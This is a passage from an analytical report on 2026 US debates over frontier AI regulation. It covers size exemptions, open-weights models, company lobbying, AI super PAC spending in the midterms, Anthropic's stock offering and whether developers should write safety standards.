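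A new laboratory with rich investors and no revenue would bear the cost more easily. The rules would apply to it when its research spending passed $1 billion, so a $20 million cost would be less than 2% of its research budget.

Established frontier companies could benefit from the first company's difficulties, so the capture argument has some merit even with the exemption. But Congress could fix most of the problem by phasing in the duties between, say, $500 million and $2 billion in revenue. The industry-wide fund that Anthropic suggested for paying evaluators would also help if companies contributed according to their revenue.

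Kahn compared AI regulation to food safety rules, which are probably easier for large restaurant chains to follow, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is less reassuring about frontier AI, which has only a few competitors and costs far more to enter.

### How would downloadable models fare?

Size exemptions would protect small developers of downloadable models, but probably not a company as large as Meta. Under any rule that judges a model together with its safeguards, a downloadable Meta model would look riskier than a version of Claude or ChatGPT with the same abilities. An evaluator of a closed model can take account of the developer's filters, monitoring and power to ban users, but anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards and run it without monitoring.

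That reflects a real difference in danger. It would also protect OpenAI and Anthropic from cheaper competitors, so self-interest and safety are again both reasons to support the same rule.

Both companies say they want to avoid a general crackdown on open-weights models. Kahn reported that Amodei favored rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks. Lehane wrote that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name", and pointed out that most downloadable models compete on cost, control and response speed rather than at the frontier. OpenAI had signed a public letter supporting both open and closed models.

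Sacks was especially concerned about "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses use. Companies often make these by further training a downloadable model. If the law counted the original training toward the total, even a model with little extra training could exceed 10²⁵ operations. Anthropic's financial tests would still exempt most of these businesses, but they would need much less legal advice if the law had a clear rule about adaptations.

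American rules would also be hard to enforce against a Chinese developer that posts its models online and does no business in the US. They would apply to American developers of downloadable models, who compete directly with the Chinese developer.

### What the companies spent on lobbying

OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly as much as in previous years. These figures come from digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent a record $3.17 million in the second quarter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026).

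Lobbying spending kept rising over the summer. According to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any big technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

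These sums show that the companies cared more about federal policy as Congress considered at least 99 AI bills, but they don't show which side each company took. Anthropic outspent OpenAI in the first half of the year while asking for stricter rules, so heavy lobbying doesn't by itself mean that a company opposes regulation.

### Who paid for the midterm campaigns?

Campaign money is easier to interpret because the main groups stated their aims. A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs dominated AI spending in the November 2026 midterms:

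| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Largest known donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Anthropic ($40 million to the nonprofit arm, which could not use it for elections) |
| Funds | About $100 million at its launch in August 2025; just over $20 million left after the midterms | More than $80 million raised by June 30, 2026 |
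| Spending on Alex Bores's race | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

The information on Leading the Future and the Bores race comes from Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). In February, Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

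Public First Action, the nonprofit at the center of its network, says it has raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic gave it $20 million in February and another $20 million in July (Anthropic, 2026). Both donations were restricted to public education and policy work, but they may have freed other donations for campaigns. Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). In April, Anthropic also set up a smaller committee, AnthroPAC, to give employees' voluntary contributions to candidates of both parties (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates*, 2026).

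The biggest contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Lehane later listed the RAISE Act among the state laws OpenAI had supported, but in this race a network partly funded by OpenAI's president, Brockman, had spent millions against one of the act's authors. Brockman gave the money personally, and a donor does not choose every race a network spends on. Still, the donations suggest that at least one of OpenAI's leaders preferred lighter rules than the company was endorsing by September. Anthropic's donations fit its public position much better.

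### Did public opinion move the companies?

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate races over the whole cycle. Sledge counted $50.7 million in spending on the primaries, including $21.3 million on the Bores race, which is slightly less than Stan's figures imply. By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to competitive general election races. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the networks had realized how unpopular AI had become.

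The results support that reading. The most the industry spent on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs had together spent $250 million, and that most of their money in competitive races went to candidates who lost. Altman had concluded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

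OpenAI's move toward stricter rules in September fits this change in mood. The company had good reason to look responsible before an election in which both parties were criticizing AI. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, told ABC News she thought talk of unproven future threats was more comfortable for Silicon Valley than questions about data centers, surveillance and the use of AI in war. Her caution is useful, but the hacking incidents behind many of the new proposals had already happened.

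Politics explains Anthropic's behavior less well. In June, Anthropic asked for the government to have the power to block models, only days after Trump had ruled out mandatory licensing in his executive order and while the company was suing his administration. A company trying to please the White House would have waited. Anthropic's position was closer to public opinion, but when officials and voters want opposite things, a political motive can be found for almost any position because it will please one group or the other.

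### The timing of Anthropic's stock offering

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. It raised about $81 billion, and the first day's trading valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

Critics had connected Anthropic's share offering to Amodei's warnings before the offering took place. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for it to slow down in September. The company was also preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf agreed that commercial pressure was making AI more dangerous but did not think the industry should police itself.

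Warnings can help sell shares by suggesting that the product is extremely powerful and presenting the company as the careful choice. But investors dislike uncertainty, and Amodei was asking for the government to be able to keep Anthropic's products off the market.

The dates do not show whether the offering influenced Anthropic's proposals. Anthropic first proposed blocking powers in June, five months before the offering, which does not look like an attempt to reassure investors. Amodei asked for a power to stop training runs on November 30, 11 days after the sale and too late to affect the price the first buyers paid. He may have held back the more alarming proposal until after the sale, or he may have finished the essay only then. EconoTimes reported that the broker Wedbush did not expect his appeal to change Anthropic's revenue or computing costs much in the near term. If investors agreed,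 Amodei risked little by publishing it.

### Should developers write the standards at all?

Twenty advocacy groups thought the companies already had too much influence over the rules. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organizations asked Congress to let "the government, not AI companies" set mandatory, enforceable safety standards. They also wanted mandatory independent audits and a federal law that let states go further. The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

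ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* found that over the previous two years, each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own safety commitments, and no outside standard had stopped them. ARI accepted that developers' expertise should inform the rules, but it wanted the government to have the final say and to carry out the first independent checks itself.

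In its June framework, Anthropic agreed with ARI on several points that would burden Anthropic, including a procedure for blocking dangerous models and victims' right to sue. It disagreed on who should decide what is safe. Under Anthropic's framework, the agency would rely on the findings of developers and their evaluators instead of writing its own standard.

Both companies would accept more outside scrutiny, but in June neither proposed that government officials should decide independently how safe a model must be. Self-interest would explain this quite well, though an innocent explanation is that officials did not yet know enough to write good standards. In his November outline, Amodei moved closer to ARI's position by proposing that an agency enforce capability thresholds, but he left open how to set them.

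The advocates had some ties to the industry's political fight. Public First had spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, one of the five people who signed the letter as individuals. The letter was therefore partly the work of people with allies among the developers, though this does not weaken the argument for public standards.

### What the evidence cannot show about motive

A public position does not show why a company took it. Amodei may sincerely believe that AI could kill millions of people and also know that strict rules would help Anthropic compete. In September he acknowledged that people had accused the company of hype and regulatory capture, and he denied it, but we cannot tell from the accusation or the denial what he would have done if safety had been bad for business.

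Companies also have more than one motive. Brockman helped fund a campaign for light regulation and later signed a memo calling for limits on superintelligence. His donations and the memo don't show whether he changed his mind, saw no conflict between the two, or wanted Congress to leave the limits to the companies.

The most useful missing evidence is what companies tell legislators in private. A company can praise a bill in public while its lobbyists try to weaken the penalties. Draft amendments would reveal this, particularly if Congress came close to passing a bill that let an agency block models. Anthropic's lobbyists would then have to decide whether to defend that clause when it could stop one of the company's own products.
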